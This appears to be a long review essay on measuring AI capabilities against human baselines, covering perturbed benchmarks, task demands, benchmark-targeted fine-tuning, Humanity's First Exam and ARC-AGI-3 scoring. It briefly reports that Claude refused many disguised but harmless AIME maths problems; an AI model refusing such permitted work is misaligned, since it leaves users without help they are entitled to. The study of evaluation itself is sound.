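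People's average agreement with the official answers was 69.7%. It was highest, at 88%, for a set of simple ethical questions. On a task of telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, it was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is "unsupportive", but people rated the remark 69 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

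A model that scored 90% on that task would only have matched the benchmark's labels more closely than most people do, but it would seem far better than people at recognising support. It could do this by learning the labellers' habits from similar items, which is a form of task-specific optimisation. Without fresh human answers, nobody would have reason to suspect this.

Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because their subjects are matters of judgement, so the 69.7% figure is weak evidence about tests in mathematics or programming. Some of the disagreement may come from converting ratings on a scale into right and wrong answers. For questions of judgement, they recommend comparing a model's answers with the full spread of people's answers instead of a single label.

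### Comparable constraints

Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) discusses how to tell deep differences between people and machines from superficial ones. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises its advice as giving machines human limits and humans machine limits, and fitting the task to whichever is performing it.

Some models in the *HumanVQA* experiment convert an image into numbers before they receive the question. People who glimpse an image and then read the question are under a roughly similar limit, so they make a fairer comparison for those models than people who know what to look for. The experiment also put people at a disadvantage, because they had to view large images on a fixed-size screen and could not zoom in. Among the eleven strongest models that read image and question together, 76% of the questions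 that a model got right and most people got wrong came from three benchmarks, including V\*, that made up only 30% of the total. The test probably understated people's ability on these benchmarks. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such images, or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

Researchers who compare animal species face the same problem. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* gives three preconditions: every animal must be able to perceive the test materials, have the motor skills to handle them, and be motivated to take part. A bird that can't grip a lever will fail a lever puzzle however clever it is. OpenAI's o3 had a similar difficulty with the ConceptARC pictures.

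Firestone's principle is good advice for inferring what a system is capable of, but it has limits. If a robot has to work from camera images, trouble with images is a real weakness, and a test that removed that difficulty would be misleading. *A comparative biology approach* describes another difficult case, a network that relies on texture because of a bias in its training images. By Firestone's principle, it would be unfair to conclude from this network that all such networks see differently from people. But its reliance on texture can reasonably count as evidence that this particular network was fitted to its dataset.

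As the example of grammatical sentences showed, having to give an explicit verdict can hide what a model knows. Developmental psychologists call such incidental challenges "task demands", and they don't affect all systems equally. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say it, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Turning a sum into a story adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the sum itself more difficult.

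Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 openly available models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on grammar, next-word prediction and two kinds of reasoning problem. They measured each ability in a more demanding way and a less demanding way. For the reasoning problems, the model either had to write out the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. For grammar and next-word prediction, they either asked the model an explicit question or used its probabilities directly.

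Models generally performed worse on the demanding version, and the drop was larger for smaller models. This difference between large and small models was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. The exception was a set of trick problems, such as working out the price of a coat when a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Hu and Frank also tested one model on two abilities at ten points during its training. For both abilities, the model performed well earlier in training on the less demanding version.

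These were small models without any fine-tuning, and current leading models may handle such demands easily. The result still shows a limit of human baselines. People find it easy to answer an explicit question about grammar, so they would score highly in either format, and their scores would not reveal that the format was holding a model back. A human baseline can show that a change is fair to people, but researchers have to vary the format for the model as well to find out whether the change is fair to it.

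### How familiarity changes "human level"

People's scores also depend on how well they know the surroundings. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real problems from one of METR's own code bases and compared maintainers, who knew the code, with contractors, who did not. Only four problems have times for both. They took maintainers 5, 20, 5 and 5 minutes, and contractors 81, 113, 69 and 93 minutes. Contractors therefore needed roughly 5 to 18 times as long, and one of their solutions still wasn't ready to use. (One contractor worked on a slightly different version of the problem.)

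Four problems are very few, and the exact ratios could easily differ elsewhere, but results from SWE-bench Verified offer some support. Kwa and colleagues had contractors try four of its problems that, by earlier estimates, an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would fix in under 15 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

METR's contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended highly ranked universities, but they often didn't know the tools and techniques used in this code base. The AI models of the time knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project. One task, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. No model completed it in about 30 runs. That failure is surprising for a task that takes five minutes, but roughly what we would expect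 from the models' results on other tasks if we use the contractor's time instead.

The choice between the two groups feeds directly into METR's measure. Kwa and colleagues calculate a model's time horizon by fitting this equation to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the model completes a task.
- t is the time the task takes people, averaged over successful attempts.
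- h is the model's time horizon.
- β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

When a task's human time t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. Suppose that people familiar with the work would need only a tenth of the time on every task. Each t would shrink to a tenth, and h would have to shrink by the same factor for the equation to fit the same successes and failures. The same model's horizon would then fall from two hours to twelve minutes. The real effect would probably be smaller, because METR designed its main tasks to require little background knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could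 do in two hours.

Human competence therefore depends on context too, and a claim that a system has reached human level is incomplete unless it says what the people already knew. Some of the maintainers' speed is specific to one code base, and they would presumably lose much of it in a different project. If an unforeseen change takes away everyone's familiarity, a system that is also new to the situation is better compared with newcomers. Experienced people are the better comparison for judging whether the system could replace them in their present jobs.

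### Tests that were made for people

Even a well-designed baseline can't establish what a test measures in a machine. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter of an OECD report, Davis explains that the designers of human tests take some abilities for granted because everyone who sits the test has them. A school science exam might include a question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but not one about whether a watermelon can be folded. Davis thought that an AI program might answer the first question correctly and fail the second.

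Davis wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model, and the examples are now dated because the best current models correctly answer nearly all of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. The underlying argument doesn't depend on those examples. An exam result is informative about people because those who have the tested skills tend to have many others that the exam doesn't cover. Machines learn differently, so they may have the tested skills without the others.

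Davis's example of the SNLI dataset shows how this can go unnoticed. The task is to read a pair of sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Programs did well on held-out pairs, and researchers took this as progress in understanding the logic of a text. Researchers later found that a program could often classify a pair from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the sentences had used simple strategies, such as adding a negation to make a contradiction. A person who does well on SNLI has presumably compared the two sentences, so a high human score would not have revealed that a program could do well without reading the first.

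Psychological tests designed for people can also mislead when given to AI systems. Ying and colleagues discuss the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to say where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. It is a reasonable test of when children start to understand that other people can hold false beliefs, but the test and its answer are very likely in a language model's training data. Understanding other minds also involves much more than false beliefs, and one review found 220 tasks and measures psychologists have used to study it.

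One reply is that people and AI systems can still be compared by their results on a shared task. METR's maintainers could judge whether a piece of code was good enough without knowing whether a person or an AI agent had written it. Ying and colleagues similarly distinguish human-level performance, which means being right as often as people, from human-like performance, which includes making similar mistakes and being unsure about the same things. A system can be human-level without being human-like. Davis also accepts that a narrow, fragile system may be useful at work if people keep it within its speciality and catch its errors.

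The reply is sound for the task that both the people and the machine performed, but it gives no reason to expect the same result on a different task. Long experience of how human abilities go together gives us reason to expect this of people, but researchers have to change the task and test the machine again to find out whether its result holds.

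## Changing the task

A change to a task is most informative when it removes something that a suspected shortcut depends on. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

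### From new wording to new tasks

Researchers have changed tasks for AI systems in roughly four ways, listed here from mild to strong.

| Change | Example | What a steady score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or numbers | The same word problem with other names and prices | Recall of the exact question or its answer |
| New rules, same reasoning | A letter puzzle with a shuffled alphabet | Dependence on the familiar rules |
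| Newly written items | This year's exam instead of last year's | Copying from any earlier item |
| A different task that needs the same ability | Repairing code instead of completing it | Fitting to a single kind of task |

The order is only approximate. A new item in a familiar style may be easier for a system fitted to the task than an old item with different rules. The version of Olmo 3 trained on semantic duplicates of murder mysteries, for example, did just as well on mysteries with no duplicates in its training data. New items therefore rule out copying but not training on the same type of question.

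Success on a new task is generally stronger evidence of a wider ability the more the task differs from the original, but failure also becomes harder to interpret. Two tasks never need exactly the same ability, so a system may fail because of whatever the new task adds.

### Comparing the drop with people's

The excess drop is the part of a model's drop that remains when researchers subtract people's drop:

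excess drop = (M₁ − M₂) − (P₁ − P₂)

- M₁ is the model's score on the original test, and M₂ is its score on the changed test.
- P₁ and P₂ are people's scores on the same two tests.

In an invented example, changing a task lowers a model's score from 92% to 74% and people's average score from 90% to 86%. The model has lost 18 points and people have lost 4, so the model's excess drop is 14 points. If people had fallen to 73% instead, they would have lost 17 points and the excess would be only 1. In the first case, the model probably depended on something that the change removed. In the second, the changed test was harder for everyone.

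The calculation uses four scores, each with its own sampling error. If each percentage in the first case came from 100 independent answers, the excess of 14 points would have a standard error of about 7, so it would be barely distinguishable from zero.

Scores near the ceiling can distort the excess drop. Suppose a model falls from 98% to 90% and people fall from 70% to 60%. The excess drop is −2, which makes the model look slightly more robust than people. But the model now makes five times as many errors, while people make only a third more. Comparing odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, avoids this problem, since the model's odds fall from 49 to 9 and people's fall from about 2.3 to 1.5. Odds don't help if the model gets everything right on both versions of the test, because the change may have made the task harder for it without lowering its score. Scores near the floor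 can also hide an effect, because they have little room to fall.

The formula also assumes that the change adds no task demand that is harder for the model than for people. Researchers have argued about whether this assumption holds for analogy puzzles.

### Analogies with unfamiliar alphabets

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on several kinds of analogy puzzle. In one kind, the string "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". The alphabet is so common in training data that GPT-3 might have been continuing familiar sequences without working out the analogy. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) therefore tried the puzzles with a made-up alphabet. They also tested people, but only to confirm that the new puzzles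 were valid.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) set analogy puzzles in altered alphabets. They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the solver the new order. They gave 14 puzzles to each of 263 people and also tested three GPT models. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse as the alphabet became less familiar. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The gap was much smaller on the most complex puzzles, where people solved 26% and GPT-4 about 20%, but scores that low leave little room for a changed alphabet to make a difference.

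Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of digits with one empty cell for the solver to fill. In the original puzzles, the empty cell was always at the bottom right. They made one set with the empty cell in a random position and another with symbols in place of digits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the excess drop calculated from those percentages.

| | Original | Empty cell moved | Symbols for digits |
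|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4's excess drop | | 38.9 | 0.7 |

GPT-4 scored almost ten points higher than people when the empty cell came last, but almost thirty points lower when the cell was moved. It could locate the cell, since it gave the right position in all nine cases that Lewis and Mitchell checked. One possible reason for the drop is that a language model produces text in order, so it can fill the last cell by continuing the pattern but can't do this for a cell in the middle. GPT-4 may well have been able to find the patterns, but it could use that ability in fewer situations than its original score suggested.

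Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected either group. GPT-4's success evidently didn't depend on the digits, although the symbol version left out puzzles in which the digits count up or down, because symbols have no natural order. The two changes to the same test supported opposite conclusions, and a researcher who had tried only one could have been misled.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to the shuffled-alphabet results in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a made-up alphabet forces the solver to count positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. In their tests, GPT-4 did worse than people on puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, but a version that could write and run code did about as well as people. It used the code only to find the letters' positions, without being told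 to.

This is good evidence that much of the drop came from trouble with counting. It isn't conclusive, because the models that Lewis and Mitchell tested could usually name the next letter in a made-up alphabet when asked, and the simplest puzzles require little more. People also don't need a program to count letters. But the shuffled alphabet was a poor test of whether GPT-4 could reason by analogy at all.

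### Word problems with new numbers

The best-known test with altered numbers, *GSM-Symbolic*, has no human scores. To build it, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Google's Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and OpenAI's o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%, but GPT-4o hardly changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

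A second version added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Asked how many kiwis he has, o1-mini subtracted the five small ones. On these problems GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models of the time imitated reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

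That conclusion was too strong for the evidence. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect such variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they didn't test any schoolchildren. This is a reasonable guess for changed names. It is less safe for the problem with the small kiwis, because pupils may learn to expect that every number in a school problem has a use. Some of them might also subtract the five small kiwis. Without human scores, nobody can calculate how much more the models' scores dropped than people's would.

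The new numbers were also larger than the old ones. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not independent. The difference between original and new versions was statistically significant for only eight models. For four of those eight, it was no longer significant after a correction for the size of the numbers. One small model, Microsoft's phi-2, no longer showed a significant difference when it could write its solution as a program and the computer did the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues thought that reliance on learned patterns was the most likely explanation for only two models. The results show how easily a difference in difficulty can be mistaken for a failure of reasoning, but not how larger models would have done,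 because all 20 were open models with under 30 billion parameters.

### Newer models on reworded questions

Stronger models now cope with most of these changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic. New formats and paraphrases had little effect on the stronger models, and only GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, had its performance collapse when the researchers added distracting material.

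More drastic changes still lower some models' scores. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards or writing the text around the edge of a rectangle. They told the models how to undo each disguise. The leading commercial models mostly coped, except for Claude, which refused many of the disguised problems. A refusal counts as a wrong answer but is weak evidence about mathematical ability. Scores fell far more for some models that anyone can download, by up to 54% on average. The researchers describe the disguises as trivial for a person with pen and paper, which is plausible for backwards words but less obvious for a long problem with its letters in a zigzag.

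Spelling mistakes can also lower scores. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 97% of 100 GSM8K questions right as written, 93% with simulated keyboard errors and 82% with swapped letters. Swapped letters make a text harder for anyone to read, which may explain part of the drop. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that scores fall most when researchers change the meaning of a problem and its names or numbers together.

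The result can also depend on who writes the new versions. Reddy M and Karmakar (*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, 2026) had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The average score of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the best of the six on the original questions, fell from 83.3% to 69.8%, which suggests that the familiar wording had helped it. GPT-4o itself rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. With only 100 questions, that rise could be chance, but a model may also do better on questions it has reworded itself.

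### Humanity's First Exam

The most recent large test of this kind is Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues started from social media posts that mocked leading models for failing at simple tasks. They grouped such failures under 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects, putting things in order, or noticing a false assumption in a question, and then wrote new questions for each. A question had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and embarrassing for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models from early to mid-2026 also had to get it wrong in four tries.

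The team wrote four variants of each question by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the picture. The answer could change, but the logic and difficulty were supposed to stay the same. They dropped families that people found too hard, then those with ambiguous wording or faulty answers, and finally one variant from each remaining family. This left 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 316 of the questions include an image.

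Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools. The measure of consistency that brought the top five down from 96–98% on a single try to about 86% is the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all right, for all four questions in a family:

R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄, where rⱼ = C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

- R is the reliability score for one family.
- cⱼ is the number of right answers out of six on question j.
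- C(n, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things out of n. C(6, 4) is 15, and C(5, 4) is 5.

If a model answers three of the four questions correctly on all six tries and the fourth on five of six, R is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or one third, although 23 of its 24 answers were right. The best of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 18.6%, although it got 68.7% right on a single try.

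Rewording alone no longer seems to be much of a problem for strong models. Among the top 12, the rate of success on all four tries differed by at most 4.5 points between the original questions and the variants. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the originals were also new, so the models had no familiar version to rely on. The team also kept only variants that at least one earlier model had failed.

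A model that lacked an ability should tend to fail several questions in the same family. But when one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a family, they were usually all on a single question, and failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. Different models, however, often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions together had only 11 wrong answers.

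Something in particular questions causes models from different companies to fail, so these failures are neither random slips nor signs that a whole ability is missing. The models might share a weakness, or those variants might be harder than others of the same question. People's scores on the variants could help to decide between these explanations, but the team tested people only on the original questions.

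About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. (Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors, and a second AI model arrived at 72%.) More time to reason hardly helped on visual questions. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its reliability score only from 67% to 70% on these questions, but from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following ones. People, by contrast, were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones, where they made careless errors such as leaving out a letter.

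Another 8% of wrong answers look more like those of a fitted system. In these, the model either gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition had changed or accepted a false premise. They make up less than 1% of all answers, but only some of the questions could produce this error.

Humanity's First Exam can't establish how often models fail at simple things in ordinary use, because the team chose questions that models had got wrong. But it provides evidence against the idea that the best current models succeed only on familiar wording. It also shows that these models are less capable with pictures than with text, a difference that a high score on a text-only benchmark would hide.

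### From one coding benchmark to other coding tasks

The tests so far all keep roughly the same kind of task. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the task changes. It uses seven published models that other teams had fine-tuned on records of agents fixing software problems, to raise their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Each scored 13 to 33 points higher on that benchmark than the model it started from.

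If the training had improved the models' general programming ability, they should also have done better on other tasks in the same code. Shibaev and colleagues chose Django, a web-development framework that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and made three tests from it. In one, the model writes the missing body of a method (a short unit of code) from its description. In another, it writes the second half of a method after seeing the first half. In the third, it finds and repairs a broken method using an error report. The team also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles.

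| Test | Models that improved (of 7) | Range of changes in points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | +13.4 to +33.2 |
| Writing a missing method | 6 | −47.1 to +4.7 |
| Finishing a method | 1 | −48.8 to +0.8 |
| Repairing a method | 1 | −33.4 to +4.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | −8.5 to +2.1 |

The models got worse in 18 of the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench. The largest drops came from one small model that often failed to follow the instructions, so they don't show that it had lost the ability to program. Most of the other changes are only a few points, and each model tried about 350 methods only once, so many of these changes could be chance. Six of the seven models did slightly better at writing missing methods, which may be a small amount of real transfer. But six of the seven got worse at repair, the closest of the four tasks to what they had practised, which is hard to reconcile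 with a broad improvement.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models of their own on each of the three Django tasks. All six versions improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they were trained on, but they got worse in 13 of 18 comparisons on the other tasks.

These experiments are the most direct evidence here of task-specific optimisation, but they have two important limits. SWE-bench tests agents that search through a project, run programs and revise their work, whereas the Django tests asked for a single answer without tools. The extra training may have taught skills that carry over to other agent work but that the Django tests could not detect. The models were also small and open, with at most 32 billion parameters, and a short burst of narrow training differs from how companies build leading models. Shibaev and colleagues accept that coding ability has improved over successive generations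 of large models. Their results give reason to doubt claims of general improvement when the only evidence is a higher score on the benchmark that the developers trained for.

### New mathematics

The strongest opposing evidence comes from mathematics. In July 2026 AFP reported, in "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest", that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored full marks in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad uses new problems every year, so neither system could have copied answers from earlier papers.

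Open problems provide even stronger evidence, because there is no existing solution for a system to recall. Kelly and colleagues mention two results from autumn 2026. One is formally verified progress, made with the help of AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The other is a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean. A system also can't guess its way to a long proof that passes a computer's check.

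However, heavy optimisation for one domain can also produce new results. Chess programs face unfamiliar positions in almost every game and find moves that no person has played, but they can only play chess. Mathematics is well suited to the same intensive training because a computer can check formal proofs automatically, so a system can practise on as many as its developers' budget allows. Automatic checking also lets a system make many attempts and keep only the one that works, so a published proof shows that the system can succeed but not how often it does.

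The comparison with chess is limited because chess has one fixed set of rules, while mathematics contains many fields with their own objects and methods. A routine technique is also unlikely to solve a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. Systems that solve such problems can generalise widely within mathematics, which puts them far beyond local generalisation on Chollet's range.

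Mitchell's essay quotes a group of AI researchers who warned against inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from Olympiad problems, arguing that expertise also requires common sense, adaptability and much else. The proofs of 2026 have largely resolved that concern for mathematics itself, because proving new theorems is what expert mathematicians do, but they don't show whether the systems have common sense or adaptability in other settings. To find out, researchers would have to give the same systems, without further training, unfamiliar problems from outside mathematics that require the same kind of careful reasoning.

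## Changing the environment

A reworded question still contains everything the solver needs to answer it, but in an environment the solver usually has to act to get some of that information. Someone looking for the exit of an unfamiliar building learns only what is behind the doors they open, and has to continue from wherever a wrong turn has taken them. Changing the environment therefore tests how a system explores, remembers and corrects its mistakes, skills that matter much less when it only has to answer a question.

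How much a system has to learn depends on what changes. New scenery may confuse a system fitted to the old scenery, but a competent system has nothing to learn from it. If the controls or the laws of motion change, every system has to learn the new ones, which it can do only by acting and observing the results.

### Generated levels and animal tests

The simplest way to change an environment is to have a program generate new levels of a game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did far worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even after training on 16,000 levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended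 the method to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents sometimes needed as many as 10,000 levels before they played new ones about as well as those they had trained on.

Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator still measures what Chollet calls local generalisation, the ability to handle new examples from a known source, and it can miss a serious fault. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, and agents trained on the ordinary game often ran past it to the end. The agents had learned to run to the right. No number of ordinary levels could have revealed this, because running to the right always led to the coin.

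The Animal-AI tests vary much more. An agent searches a small three-dimensional arena for food, and many of the tests imitate experiments on animals, such as reaching food behind a transparent barrier by first moving away from it. Entrants in a 2019 competition could train their agents with the same walls, ramps and food but did not know what the tests would be. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) later compared AI agents with 52 children aged six to ten. The agents and children did about equally well at simple navigation, so the agents could evidently see and move well enough. Both groups did badly at using tools. The children did better when they had to take a detour or keep track of food that had gone out of sight, but they had years of experience with real objects, while the agents had experience only of the arena.

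### ARC-AGI-3

The most ambitious test of this kind so far is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, launched in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games, or environments. Each uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Depending on the environment, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. Each environment has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction.

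The instructions for AI models in ARC-AGI-3 begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nobody tells the models what counts as winning or what the keys do, so they have to find out by experiment. The task therefore changes together with the environment, and readers can't tell from a low score whether a model misjudged the goal or misunderstood how the environment works.

The designers tried to make prior knowledge nearly useless. The environments contain no letters, numbers or conventional symbols, such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. To rule out success by luck, software played the levels at random for up to a million moves. The designers wanted random play to win a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. They allowed exceptions for the first levels, and random play wins one of these about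 once in 355 attempts.

Each environment also had to differ from existing games and from the other environments. The developers considered two environments too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. For example, if each separate solution took 400 lines of code, the pair would fail if a single 400-line program solved both environments. If the shortest joint program had 550 lines, the pair would pass, even though the two solutions shared 250 lines.

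This check is more lenient than it sounds. A program that solves both environments also solves each one alone, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to either. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, a joint program can be half their total length only when one program solves both environments with nothing added. Real programs are rarely that short, but the check probably still catches little more than near-copies.

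Of the 135 environments, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private" and are used to test commercial models, so the models' developers could in principle record them. The remaining 55 are fully private and are used for a competition. The foundation made the 110 private environments different in kind from the public ones because it believed that developers had trained models on large numbers of puzzles resembling its earlier tests. It is unclear which are harder, because the paper describes the private ones as harder for both people and AI, while the foundation's testing policy describes the public set as harder than the semi-private one.

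A high score on the public set proves very little. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on it by replaying human players' moves, an almost pure case of task-specific optimisation.

### The human standard

The foundation had about ten members of the public try each environment at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person was new to the environment and had one attempt, normally limited to 20 minutes. The foundation paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment they solved. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people received the same information as the models.

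The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two people fully solved each one. It tested people on 414 candidate environments and kept only those that met this standard. A typical person does not solve them all. In the published records for the public set, people completed the whole environment in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one environment solved it, but only two of 14 solved another, called BP35.

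To judge efficiency, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed a level by how many actions they took. The standard is the median number of actions, or the higher of the middle two counts if the number of people is even. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count. It relaxed the rule partly because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put that standard out of reach, however well a player did afterwards.

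People who got stuck on a level don't count towards its standard, just as METR left failed attempts out of its estimates of how long tasks take. The "median person" is therefore a fairly efficient first-time player, not an average member of the public. On some levels the median comes from very few people. Only two people finished the last level of BP35, so its standard is the slower of the two.

### How the score works

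A model receives a score for each level it completes:

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

- S is the score for the level.
- h is the human standard, in actions.
- a is the number of actions the model took.

If the human standard is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it earns (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it earns 25%. Squaring the ratio prevents a model from doing well by trying everything until something works. In official tests, a model that needed 100 actions wouldn't get the 1%, because the foundation stops it after five times the human number of actions to save money. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

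The paper gives two different maximum scores for a level. Its formula limits the ratio h/a to 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, set the maximum at 1.15, as the text does. The difference affects only how far a high score on one level can offset a low score on another, because the overall score for an environment cannot exceed 100%.

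An environment's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. With six levels, the weights add up to 21, so the last level is worth 6/21, or about 29%. The score for an unfinished environment is also capped, so a model that completes only the first five of six levels can score at most 15/21, or about 71%, however quickly it plays. The final score is the average over all environments.

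Very different players can therefore get similar scores. A model would score 25% if it completed every level with twice as many actions as the human standard, and 29% if it matched that standard on the first three levels of every six-level environment and then got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates, from records of people's games, that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. A model that scored 60% could be well above the average tester but still below the official human standard.

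### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private set. Its successor scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

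The lower score comes from the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model saves. The higher score comes from a "provider adapter", which uses the company's own memory-management software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it gets too long (compaction).

Later models show the same split. The standard-harness scores for the last three models in the table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports results that the foundation released on 4 December.

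| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

ARC Prize lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming a harness, but it presumably comes from an adapter, since the standard score is much lower. The harness also changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points under the standard harness but is slightly behind with adapters.

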